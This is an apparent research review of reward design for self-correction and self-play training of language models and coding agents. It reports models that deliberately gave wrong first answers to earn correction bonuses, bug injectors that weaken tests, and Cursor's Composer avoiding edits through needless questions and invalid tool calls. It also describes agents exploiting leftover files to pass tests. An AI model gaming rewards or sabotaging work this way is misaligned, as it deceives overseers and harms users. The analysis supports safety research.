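For α = 10, the limit is 9/11, or about 0.82. The gap is about that large when the model's mistakes are unintentional. After SCoRe training, the model kept 97.7 percent of its right answers on MATH and corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong ones, a gap of 0.83. But a model that knows the right answer and writes a wrong one can correct it almost every time, so the gap is close to zero and the model gets a reward of about 11 instead of 2.

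Potential-based shaping would remove this incentive by also adding αr₁ for the first answer, which is the rise from a starting potential of zero. The total would become r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so two right answers would total 12 and a correction would total 11. However, the reward would then no longer favour corrections, and the model could go back to never revising. If both answers get credit for the total, any reward that makes a correction worth more than two right answers also makes it worthwhile to get the first answer wrong on purpose and then correct it.

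### How SCoRe separates the two answers

In SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues avoid this dilemma by giving each attempt credit only for its own immediate reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. The first answer therefore gets r₁ and nothing from the later bonus, so a deliberate mistake there only reduces its reward.

With a discount factor γ between the attempts, the first answer's credit would be

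r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

The weight on r₁ is negative when γα exceeds 1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which gives 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂, and the model again learned not to revise. With γ = 0.8 and α = 10, the credit would be −7r₁ + 8.8r₂, which would reward deliberate mistakes in the first answer. They report no run with that combination, so their results don't show whether a model would learn to exploit it.

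Training has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original ones. Since the model can't easily increase its reward by improving its first answer, it has to learn to correct that answer. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards and the bonus applies. The KL penalty is now weak, with a tenth of its earlier weight on MATH. The first answer is therefore protected mainly by a reward that depends only on its own correctness.

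| Training on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 |

First-attempt accuracy was the same with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that it spoiled first answers. With the bonus, the model got nine more second answers right on a test of 500 problems, which is a modest gain. SCoRe mostly taught the model to keep right answers. Training cut the share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, but raised the share on which it corrected a wrong answer only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent.

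The gain was larger on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained with SCoRe on a different set, went from 52.4 percent on the first attempt to 64.6 percent on the second, a gain of 12.2 points. The untrained model went from 53.7 to 56.7 percent, a gain of 3.0 points. The trained model did worse on the first attempt by only two problems, and the researchers did not report a HumanEval run without the bonus.

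### Two models that did spoil their first answers

Tang and colleagues tested a bonus without separating the credit. Their reward was the final chart's score, plus 0.1 if that score was higher than the first chart's. This gains-only bonus was the same for a tiny improvement as for a large one. The model began to write extremely poor first programs on purpose so that it could earn the bonus by improving on them. Only 64.5 percent of first programs ran at all, compared with 91.8 percent under the same training without the bonus.

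| Training reward | First chart's score | Second chart's score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Final score + bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Final score + half the first score + bonus | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt, then final score | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

The final charts in the second row are as good as those in the first, so checking the finished work would not have revealed the exploit. Measuring how often the model improved its work would have been misleading, because the exploiting model looks by far the best at self-correction.

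Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observed a more harmful case in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*. Their model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, solves problems that include images. It writes two answers in a single response, separated by a special marker, and receives one reward for the whole response. When the reward depended only on the second answer, the two answers were almost equally accurate throughout training, so the model had learned little about correcting itself.

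The researchers then tried a reward from earlier work that gives 1 for a correction, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones, and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. These values equal r₂ − 0.25r₁, so a right first answer lowers the model's reward by 0.25 unless it makes the second answer more likely to be right.

After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly but give a wrong first answer, and then make a trivial correction. Training became unstable, and the model's overall reasoning deteriorated. The extra reward for a correction was far smaller than SCoRe's, but here it affected the training of the first answer.

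### The Microsoft study

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, a Microsoft Research study, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to answer a question, argue against their own answer, judge whether the alternative proposed in that argument is right, and then commit to a final answer. The aim is a model that keeps right answers when someone challenges them and gives up wrong ones.

The study warns that rewarding corrections gives the model an incentive to make its first answer worse, and says that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase". It doesn't say which reward caused the exploit or how much first-answer accuracy fell.

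The published reward gives 1 point for a right first answer and 1 for a right final answer. A right final answer earns 2 points instead if the first answer and the challenge were both wrong, since the model then has to find the right answer by itself. The model loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer and 0.5 for rejecting a right challenge and ending up wrong. It also gets 0.4 for judging the challenge correctly and a penalty for unreadable answers, both of which the table leaves out.

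| First answer | Challenge | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |

Training credits both answers with their total reward. A deliberate mistake earns a lower total on average than a right first answer. At best it earns the same, and only if the challenge is also wrong and the model then recovers.

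Abbasloo and Cheng compared designs at the same training step and found that first-answer accuracy did not fall. The final answer copied the challenger's answer in 39 to 42 percent of cases in the runs that rewarded the judgement, compared with 69 percent in a run that rewarded only the first answer, so copying doesn't explain the better final answers. The share of unreadable answers stayed below 2 percent, except in one set of SCoRe runs.

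The table gives first-answer accuracy averaged over nine benchmarks. For the trained models, the ranges are standard deviations across three training runs.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| First answer only | 54.1 ± 0.1% | 37.0 ± 0.4% |
| Self-disagreement | 55.6 ± 0.4% | 36.9 ± 0.5% |
| SCoRe | 55.3 ± 0.3% | 32.9 ± 3.7% |

Almost any training raises accuracy above the untrained model's, so the useful comparison is with training on first answers only. Self-disagreement did no worse than that on either model. This is good evidence that the reward is safe for first answers, but we can learn little from it about how readily models exploit a worse reward.

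Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing that. It gave a reward of only 0.5 for a right first answer and added 0.3 for a correction the model made by itself. Two right answers then received 1.5 in total, while a wrong first answer followed by an unaided correction received 2.3. First-answer accuracy was still 70.6 percent, compared with 71.0 percent under the main reward. However, this was a single run measured at step 150, and Ding and colleagues' model took about 200 steps to learn its trick.

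### Why were SCoRe's first answers weaker on Gemma?

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models with SCoRe, using α = 10 and the same two stages. On Qwen3-8B, the first answers were as good as those from other methods. On Gemma-2 9B, they were about four points worse than after training on first answers only, and their accuracy varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points on the SAT mathematics questions.

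We would expect this pattern if some runs had begun to spoil their first answers, but there are more ordinary explanations. SCoRe spends half its training keeping first answers close to the original model's, which left only 50 steps for improving them on Gemma. Around 5 percent of its first answers during training were also counted as wrong because they were unreadable.

How credit passes between the attempts could matter too. The replication used rewards "per turn, with no discounting across turns". If this means the first answer also gets full credit for the second answer's reward, the replication reversed the setting that protects first answers in the original SCoRe. With α = 10, a deliberate mistake followed by a correction would then earn 11, compared with 2 for two correct answers. If it means each answer gets credit only for its own reward, this incentive does not exist. The accuracy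 figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart. It would help to check whether the wrong first answers followed correct reasoning, as they did in Ding and colleagues' model.

### Which safeguards work?

Rewarding a correct first answer stops the model from spoiling it only if the reward is large enough. If both answers share credit for the total reward, a correct first answer must receive at least α to cancel the incentive created by a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). Giving the first answer full weight is therefore enough in the Microsoft reward, but a reward of 1 for a correct first answer would not be enough to offset SCoRe's bonus if credit were shared.

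In Tang and colleagues' experiment, adding half the first chart's score to the reward stopped the model from spoiling that chart, but the model went back to repeating its code. The added term did not completely remove the incentive to spoil the first chart, because lowering its score by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduces the reward by 0.005 and can still secure the bonus of 0.1. The model apparently never learned to make such small reductions, since it improved only 2.2 percent of its charts.

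Tang and colleagues got better results when the revisions shared the same first attempt. In the first stage of their final method, the model writes a first program and then eight different revisions of it. Training compares the revisions with each other and does not apply to the first program. Because all eight start from the same score, no bonus for improvement is needed.

The comparison is also fairer to a model that keeps a right answer. With SCoRe's rewards, a second answer gets 1 if it keeps a right answer and 11 if it corrects a wrong one. In a group split evenly between the two, the average would be 6, so keeping a right answer would score below average and training would discourage it.

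A second stage trains both attempts on the final score alone. The resulting model produced the best final charts in the comparison and still improved 12.1 percent of its charts between attempts. When the researchers added the bonus and half the first score to this stage, the model repeated its code 81.1 percent of the time.

Ding and colleagues kept the reward that had caused the exploit, but in the first stage they excluded the first answer from training and used a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model's. The second answers gradually became better than the first. They had also begun to recombine first and second answers from different responses to create more examples of corrections, so excluding the first answer from training may not explain all of the improvement. In the second stage, they trained the first answer only in examples where the rewards for answering well and for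 correcting did not conflict.

Freezing the first answer removes the incentive to spoil it while the freeze lasts, but also prevents the model from learning directly to give a better first answer. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) calculate how much credit an attempt should get when the goal is to be right within a fixed number of attempts and a checker stops the model once it succeeds. A right answer gets 1, and a wrong one gets the probability that a later attempt will succeed. If that probability is 0.3, a right first answer gets 0.7 more than a wrong one. A wrong answer can therefore get some credit for leading to a correction, but never more than a right one.

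Rewarding every attempt in a successful series equally gives the same result on average, but with more noise, because a wrong first answer sometimes gets full credit. Crediting each attempt only for its own success gives early attempts too much weight. Ildiz and colleagues correct this by multiplying each attempt's advantage by an estimate of the probability that all later attempts would fail. On MATH with two attempts, their method had the highest overall success rate of the three, mainly because its second attempts were better.

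Stopping after a right answer also makes a simpler reward possible. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, give a reward of 1 for success at any attempt, so a deliberate mistake adds no reward and risks failure. Their small model's accuracy rose from 45.6 to 52.5 percent when it had two attempts instead of one, while a model trained on single attempts rose only from 42.3 to 43.2 percent. With one attempt, the multi-attempt model was slightly better on average, although it did worse on two of the five tests. Liu and colleagues reduce the reward for each extra turn, so a deliberate mistake always lowers it. Unlike SCoRe, both methods need to tell the model when its answer is wrong.

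A penalty for abandoning right answers helps protect the second answer but not the first. It can increase the incentive to give a wrong first answer, because a model that starts out wrong can't incur the penalty. The penalty may not be enough to protect the second answer either. Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B to review its own answers, with a penalty for abandoning right ones but no opposing argument. When they later challenged its answers, it gave up a right one on 15.0 percent of the questions, compared with 10.3 percent for the untrained model and 12.2 percent after SCoRe. After self-disagreement training, which included such challenges, the figure was 1.0 percent.

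That model also became more stubborn. Across 17 challengers, it accepted 53.3 percent of correct challenges to its wrong answers, down from 84.1 percent before training. Raising the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2 increased the share of correct challenges it accepted by 6.5 percentage points, but reduced the share of correct answers it kept by 5.3 points.

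## When does an agent create the work it is paid to do?

An agent gains by creating its own work when it can cause a problem and loses less reward by causing it than it earns by solving it. The models that gave bad first answers to correct them later were in this position. Some researchers also have models create problems deliberately, for instance by having one copy of a model plant bugs that another copy must repair. This can be good practice, and whether it does harm depends on what each copy is rewarded for and what happens to the damaged code.

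### How large must the charge be?

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for each bug it fixes and loses c points for each bug it introduces. Planting a bug and then fixing it earns 1 − c points, so unless c is at least 1, the agent can profit from creating its own work, like the robot that cleaned up its own dirt.

The charge applies only when reviewers notice a planted bug and trace it to the agent. If that happens with probability p and the charge is c points, the average profit from planting a bug is 1 − pc, so c must be at least 1/p to remove the profit. The charge must therefore be at least 2 points if reviewers trace half of the planted bugs, and at least 5 if they trace a fifth. Records of who changed which line help with tracing, but they help less when many agents edit the same files or when a bug comes from two changes that were harmless separately.

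Finding bugs is hard. *PROBE* (2026) asked coding agents to audit 20 code repositories as they stood at the start of 2025, and compared their reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents that audited a whole repository without guidance found less than 1 percent of these bugs. With software to guide the search, the best configuration across ten models found 20.8 percent. If planted bugs were equally hard to find and only an audit could catch them, c would have to be about 4.8.

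The same experiment suggests that an agent rewarded for each fix may not need to plant bugs. The bugs the agents reported were generally real, but at most 8.1 percent of any configuration's reports matched a bug that the maintainers later fixed. An agent could therefore collect rewards for a long time by fixing bugs that did not bother anyone.

Raising the charge can also discourage honest work, because honest agents introduce bugs by accident. Suppose a new feature earns 1 point and has a 30 percent chance of containing a bug. If reviewers trace every accidental bug but only a fifth of the deliberately hidden ones, the charge of 5 points that deters sabotage takes an average of 1.5 points from an honest agent that writes the feature. This is more than the feature earns, so the agent does better by not writing it.

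A signed difference reward penalises any fall in the score, so there is no need to trace who caused it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2024), a traffic light's reward is the vehicles' accumulated waiting time at the previous step minus their accumulated waiting time now. A light that held cars back to release them later would lose reward while the queue grew. The light also loses reward when rush hour begins, but if its choices don't affect how many cars arrive, this loss does not favour one way of running the light over another.

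That protection fails if the agent can move the starting point before measurement begins. Some electricity companies give customers a rebate for using less than their usual amount, called the baseline, on days of high demand. Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, calculated that when the baseline is an average of past use, a customer who wants the largest payoff will use too much electricity on ordinary days and too little on rebate days. If the average covers ten ordinary days, using one extra unit on each of them raises the baseline by one unit. With a single rebate day, this is profitable only if the rebate per unit is more than ten times the net cost of a wasted unit, so the cost of the waste can discourage manipulation.

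### Have trained agents done this?

Apart from the spoiled first answers, measured cases of trained agents causing problems in order to solve them are hard to find. Wang and Tang's customer is a mathematical model, and the cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues warned about is hypothetical. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They note that researchers mostly share such stories informally, so the published record is probably incomplete.

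The closest case in their collection comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damage to enemy units, counting both hit points and shield points. Units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. The agents repeatedly let the shields recover and attacked again instead of destroying the units when they could. If a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, destroying it at once earns 150, while stripping its shield ten times before destroying it earns 600.

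The agents did not cause the shields to recover, so a penalty for causing problems would have made no difference. They only let a problem return when they could have ended it, much as the racing boat waited for its targets to reappear. A signed difference reward would have removed the gain from doing this, because it subtracts the regained shield points regardless of what restored them.

*Tmax* (2026), which describes a way of training agents to work in a computer terminal, reports an accident that resembles sabotage. An agent deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. The attempt scored 0, so the agent gained nothing from the deletion.

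Text exercises provide weaker evidence. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* includes a written scenario in which a drone earns a point for each fire it detects and could start one itself. Its appendices include a model's plan to do so, but no drone carried it out.

Self-correction may have produced the clearest cases because sabotage is easy there. The model only has to write a worse first answer, which it will sometimes do by chance, and training can then reinforce this. By contrast, an agent that plants a bug in a large program, waits for the check to begin and then repairs the bug has to happen upon all three steps before it receives any reward.

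### Training a model to set its own problems

Self-play is training in which a program improves by competing or working with copies of itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train a language model without any problems written by people. The model invents small programming problems as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. Each problem is built from a program, an input and an output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

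Before the solver sees a problem, a computer runs the proposed program. The program must finish without an error, return something, avoid a list of risky software packages and give the same output twice. The last check is imperfect, since a program that returns the result of a random coin toss passes it half of the time. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so no model has to judge it.

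The solver then makes several attempts. If a share s of them succeed, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer earns the most for problems that the solver can solve, but only rarely, and loses 1 point for an invalid problem. The solver gets 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable one.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 coding models and averaged their scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for the model with 3 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 for the 7-billion model and from 40.1 to 53.3 for the 14-billion model. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although all the training problems were about code. The 7-billion model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on human-selected problems.

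### One role plants bugs and another repairs them

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real code repositories. One model plays both an injector, which plants a bug, and a solver, which repairs it. The injector starts with a working repository and has to find out how to run its tests. It then damages the code and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver sees the damaged repository and the original tests, which specify what the repaired code must do.

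A bug must pass automatic checks before it reaches the solver. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is added, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. The bug must also change a minimum number of files. The system restores each changed file separately and checks that at least one failing test then passes, which prevents padding with irrelevant edits.

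The injector receives a reward of −1 for an invalid bug. For a valid bug, it receives −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that repair the bug. The table compares this reward with the proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* when the solver makes eight attempts.

| Successful attempts out of 8 | *Absolute Zero* proposer | Self-play SWE-RL injector |
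|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The injector's reward is highest when the solver succeeds in exactly one of eight attempts, but aiming for that rate is risky. If the solver has a 1/8 chance of repairing a bug on each attempt, it fails all eight 34 percent of the time, and the injector then receives a reward of −0.8. For a repair probability p, the injector's expected reward is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8, which is highest at about p = 0.26. Wei and colleagues give the best target as around 0.2.

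The solver gets 1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failure. Although both roles use the same model, the rewards don't encourage it to fail repairs on purpose to make its bugs look harder, because each repair attempt gets credit only for its own success.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model also did better than one trained the same way on problem descriptions and tests supplied by people. Training the model only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well, and training it only to plant bugs made it worse.

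Rewarding the injector based on how often the solver succeeded contributed little to these gains. When Wei and colleagues rewarded it only for valid bugs, the results were almost the same. They suggest that a single noisy success rate gives the injector too little information to learn what makes a bug suitable. The injector's instructions mattered more. When told simply to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes gave the solver better practice.

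In *A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the proposer receives no reward. A model writes programs that generate problems about charts, tables and geometry, and the programs stay fixed while only the solver trains. The system brings in new problems when training records show that the old ones no longer produce a mix of right and wrong answers. The average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.77 to 61.05, so a model can evidently benefit from created work even when nothing is rewarded for creating it. Choosing the new problems by difficulty was no better than choosing them at random.

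### Hard problems are not always useful ones

A proposer whose reward depends on difficulty can find ways to make problems difficult without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues describe several theoretical examples. A bug injector could make the program fail at random, at exactly the rate that earns it the most reward, and disguise the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the fault. It could also set only one narrow kind of problem, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, and adjust the length as the solver improves. The injector would keep earning its best reward after the solver had stopped learning anything useful. Their remedy is to base the bugs on many real repositories and to stop the injector from moving far from its original instructions.

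A simulated robotics experiment came close to such a failure. In PAIRED, a method for generating training environments, a designer program is rewarded with the difference between two agents' scores, which encourages it to create tasks that one agent can do and the other can't yet. According to Dharna and colleagues, when the designer could change the forces on a robot's joints during an attempt, it appeared to distinguish between the two agents. It made the task easier for one and pushed harder against the other, which raised its reward without providing useful training. The researchers did not establish how it distinguished them.

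Self-play on code repair has gone wrong more gradually. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave a bug generator 1 point when the fixer's repair rate fell within a middle range, and penalized it for invalid bugs and for bugs that the fixer always or never repaired. The generator's bugs became harder, and the fixer got better at repairing them. But the bugs also became less realistic, and the fixer's performance on human-written bugs improved at first and then declined.

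Choi and colleagues added a reward for creating bugs that resemble those in a small reference collection, and mixed some of the reference bugs into the fixer's training. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 percentage points over ordinary self-play, with gains of 11 points on bugs from language models and 3.4 points on those involving people. Some of the improvement may come simply from practising on the reference bugs, which came from the same four kinds of source as the test bugs.

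Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, found another kind of waste, in which every attempt to repair a planted bug has the same result. Of 63 bugs, the model failed all four attempts on 47 and succeeded in all four on 3, so in 79.4 percent of the groups GRPO had no difference in results to learn from. Their injector, which plants the bugs, earns 1 point only if its bug is useful for training. A bug that the model never repairs counts if a stronger teacher model repairs it at least half of the time, because the model can then learn from the teacher's solution. A bug that the model sometimes repairs counts if the teacher does better. The teacher stays frozen and both models receive the same bug, so the teacher can't learn to collude with the injector.

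| Training | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play + teacher's solutions | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| *SWE-growth* | 31.7% | 17.2% |

The lead over self-play with the teacher's solutions is about 13 of the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro. It can't be credited to the injector's reward alone, because Liang and colleagues also changed which bugs the model trained on.

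### Deleting features for Composer 2.5

Commercial developers create work in a similar way. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its coding model Composer 2.5 with 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous version. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one type, called feature deletion. An agent receives a codebase with many tests and removes the code for particular features while keeping the rest working. The model in training must then rebuild them, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass.

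As the model improved, it found ways around the intended work. In two examples from Cursor, it recovered information about missing code from files that other software had left behind or compiled, instead of working out the design itself. Cursor discovered this with monitoring agents. Wei and colleagues guard against a related leak by deleting the repository's history, which still contains the original code, before the solver starts.

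These shortcuts are reward hacking, but not self-created work. The model did not delete the features to earn a reward for restoring them, and Cursor does not mention any reward for the deletion. The shortcuts worked because the deletion left enough traces for the model to pass the tests without the skill the task was meant to teach.

### Where the damage ends up

An agent that plants bugs in a customer's program chooses the damage it is rewarded for repairing, and any bugs it leaves unrepaired are faults in the finished product. In self-play SWE-RL, the injector plants bugs in an isolated copy of a repository. The trainers keep the model and can discard the copy, so an unrepaired bug there wastes only some computing time.

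The solver also has little to gain from making work for itself, even though some of its failures become new tasks. Wei and colleagues turn failed repairs into further bugs because failed repairs resemble the mistakes programmers make when they try to fix something. A solver that failed on purpose would lose 1 point and could win back at most 1 by repairing the result later, for a total of at most 0, whereas repairing the original bug immediately earns 1.

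The habits the model learns are harder to discard than the code. A model trained to inject bugs practises breaking software and weakening the tests that would reveal the bugs, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse this ability to produce vulnerable or misleading code. Repair benchmarks only measure whether a model's repairs pass the tests, so their scores can't show whether a model trained this way would plant bugs in ordinary work.

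### Could a learner gain by forgetting?

Some rewards are for learning itself. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a curious agent for improvements in its predictions rather than for its prediction errors. An agent that kept watching random images in a maze would soon stop earning this reward, because it couldn't get better at predicting them. In teacher-student curriculum learning, which Matiisen and colleagues introduced in 2017, a teacher program chooses tasks on which the student's score is changing quickly. The teacher counts falls as well as rises, so the student returns to tasks it has begun to forget.

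Whether a learner can earn reward by forgetting and relearning depends on how the reward treats drops in score, as it does for an agent that plants bugs and then fixes them. If a learner's score drops from 0.7 to 0.5 and then recovers to 0.7, a reward for gains only gives it 0.2 in total, a reward for the size of any change gives it 0.4, and a signed difference gives it zero. Counting drops as positive is reasonable when choosing what to practise, but it would therefore be a bad reward for a learner that could influence its own score.

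A teacher could also gain reward from a student's forgetting if it is rewarded only for improvement on the task it has just chosen. If practising either of two tasks raises its score by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2, the teacher can alternate between them and earn 0.2 every time while the student makes no overall progress. If the reward instead adds up the changes in both scores after every lesson, it is zero.

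*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues) describes the proposer's reward as a measure of how much the model can expect to learn, but the formula uses only the solver's current success rate. A problem that the solver gets right 25 percent of the time gives the proposer a reward of 0.75, whether or not the solver ever improves. If the solver's success rate on a problem it had mastered falls from 100 to 50 percent, the proposer's reward for that problem rises from 0 to 0.5. The solver has no reason to forget deliberately, because forgetting lowers its own reward, but the proposer could gain by choosing problems that happen to disrupt what the solver already knows.

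The formulas imply these incentives but don't show that a trained system has exploited them. However, the fixer in Choi and colleagues' experiment lost some of its ability to repair human bugs. This loss did not lower the generator's basic reward, which depended only on the generator's own bugs. A signed reward for progress on a fixed set of human bugs would have turned negative when the decline began.

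## What do coding agents learn from rewards tied to their edits?

Coding agents learn to edit whenever editing earns more reward on average than leaving the code alone, so a reward tied to edits can produce too few or too many edits. Some companies reward a model when users accept its edits. Researchers have also rewarded edits for resembling a programmer's own work, for making tests pass, and for being small.

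### When is an edit worth suggesting?

Suppose an accepted edit earns a, a rejected edit costs b, and making no edit earns 0. If the user accepts an edit with probability p, its average reward is

pa − (1 − p)b,

which is positive when p is greater than b/(a + b). Below this threshold, the agent does better by leaving the code alone. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold where it was. If a rejection costs nothing, the threshold is 0 and the agent should suggest an edit at every opportunity.

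Cursor used a reward of this kind to train Tab, the model in its editor that suggests a programmer's next change. The post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) gives an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25. The average reward for making a suggestion is then positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15.

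The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code. Size matters because a fixed reward per suggestion would favour small pieces, since an edit split into three accepted parts would earn 2.25 instead of 0.75.

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If that increase is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the reduction came from suggestions they would have rejected.

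Accepting a suggestion shows only what the user thought of it at that moment. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its Copilot assistant raised the acceptance rate by 12 percent and the number of "accepted and retained characters" by 20 percent. Retention is a stricter measure because it excludes suggestions that the user accepts and then deletes.

### How Composer learned to avoid editing

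Tab is often right to make no suggestion, because the programmer can keep typing, but people who ask Composer, Cursor's coding agent, to change something rarely want it to do nothing. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions. Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and deploys it again in about five hours.

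Part of Composer's reward came from its edits. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. With the illustrative figures for Tab, an edit with a 10 percent chance of acceptance would lose 0.15 reward on average, while asking a question would lose none.

Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking and start editing. The editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. Cursor has published neither the old formula nor the new one. One simple possibility would be to subtract a penalty c for each question, so that the agent edits whenever p is greater than (b − c)/(a + b). A penalty of 0.1 would lower the threshold from 25 to 15 percent, but too large a penalty would make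 the agent edit when it should ask.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties altogether by deliberately making invalid tool calls when it was likely to fail a task. It uses tool calls to read files or run commands, for instance, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. A discarded example doesn't change the model, so it can't reinforce the invalid call directly. Penalties for failed attempts probably made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, which made invalid calls more likely because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

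Jackson and colleagues also mention splitting code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. They give this as a general example of reward hacking and don't say that Composer did it. It would be churn, whereas the questions and broken calls are ways of doing nothing.

In a test that gave some users a version of Composer 1.5 improved by this training, the measure of edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times by 10.3 percent. Persistence is a better sign of quality than immediate acceptance, but an agent can also raise it by avoiding difficult edits. If 80 of an agent's 100 edits persist and it stops making the 20 riskiest, half of which would have persisted, its rate rises from 80 to 87.5 percent although it does less useful work. The published results don't include the number of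 edits, which would show whether this happened. The fall in dissatisfied messages suggests that users benefited.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader reward for Cursor's next model. It covers how correct and succinct the code is and how well it follows software engineering principles. It also rewards good coding style and communication, and penalises habits such as creating to-do lists and not finishing them. The developers still had to add rewards during training, for example when the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments.

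They also removed GRPO's step of dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because it magnifies small differences in behaviour, such as the style or size of an edit, when all the attempts are equally correct.

### Should the reward score the patch or the repository?

A patch is a list of the lines that an edit adds and removes. A reward can be based on the patch itself or on the repository that results from applying it. Scoring the patch takes less work because it doesn't require installing and running the software.

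*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way on bug fixes from public repositories. The model wrote a patch from a description of the problem and the relevant files. The reward was −1 if the answer was wrongly formatted, and otherwise between 0 and 1 depending on how similar the patch was to the one the developers had accepted.

A standard Python function calculated the similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts. If the correct line is "if i <= n:" and the model writes "if i < n:", nine characters match and the similarity is 18/19, or about 0.95, even though the missing "=" may be the entire bug. A correct fix written in another style could score much lower. The measure does discourage padding. If the model copies a 100-character patch exactly and adds 100 unrelated characters, its score falls from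 1 to 0.67.

Even with this crude reward, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to solve 41.0 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Wei and colleagues describe this as the best published result at the time for models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The system generated 500 patches for each problem and used tests to choose one, so the figure does not measure accuracy in a single attempt.

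Training on patches also taught an early version of the model to edit every file it was shown, because its prompts contained only the files that the developers had changed. The researchers reduced the problem by including relevant files that needed no changes.

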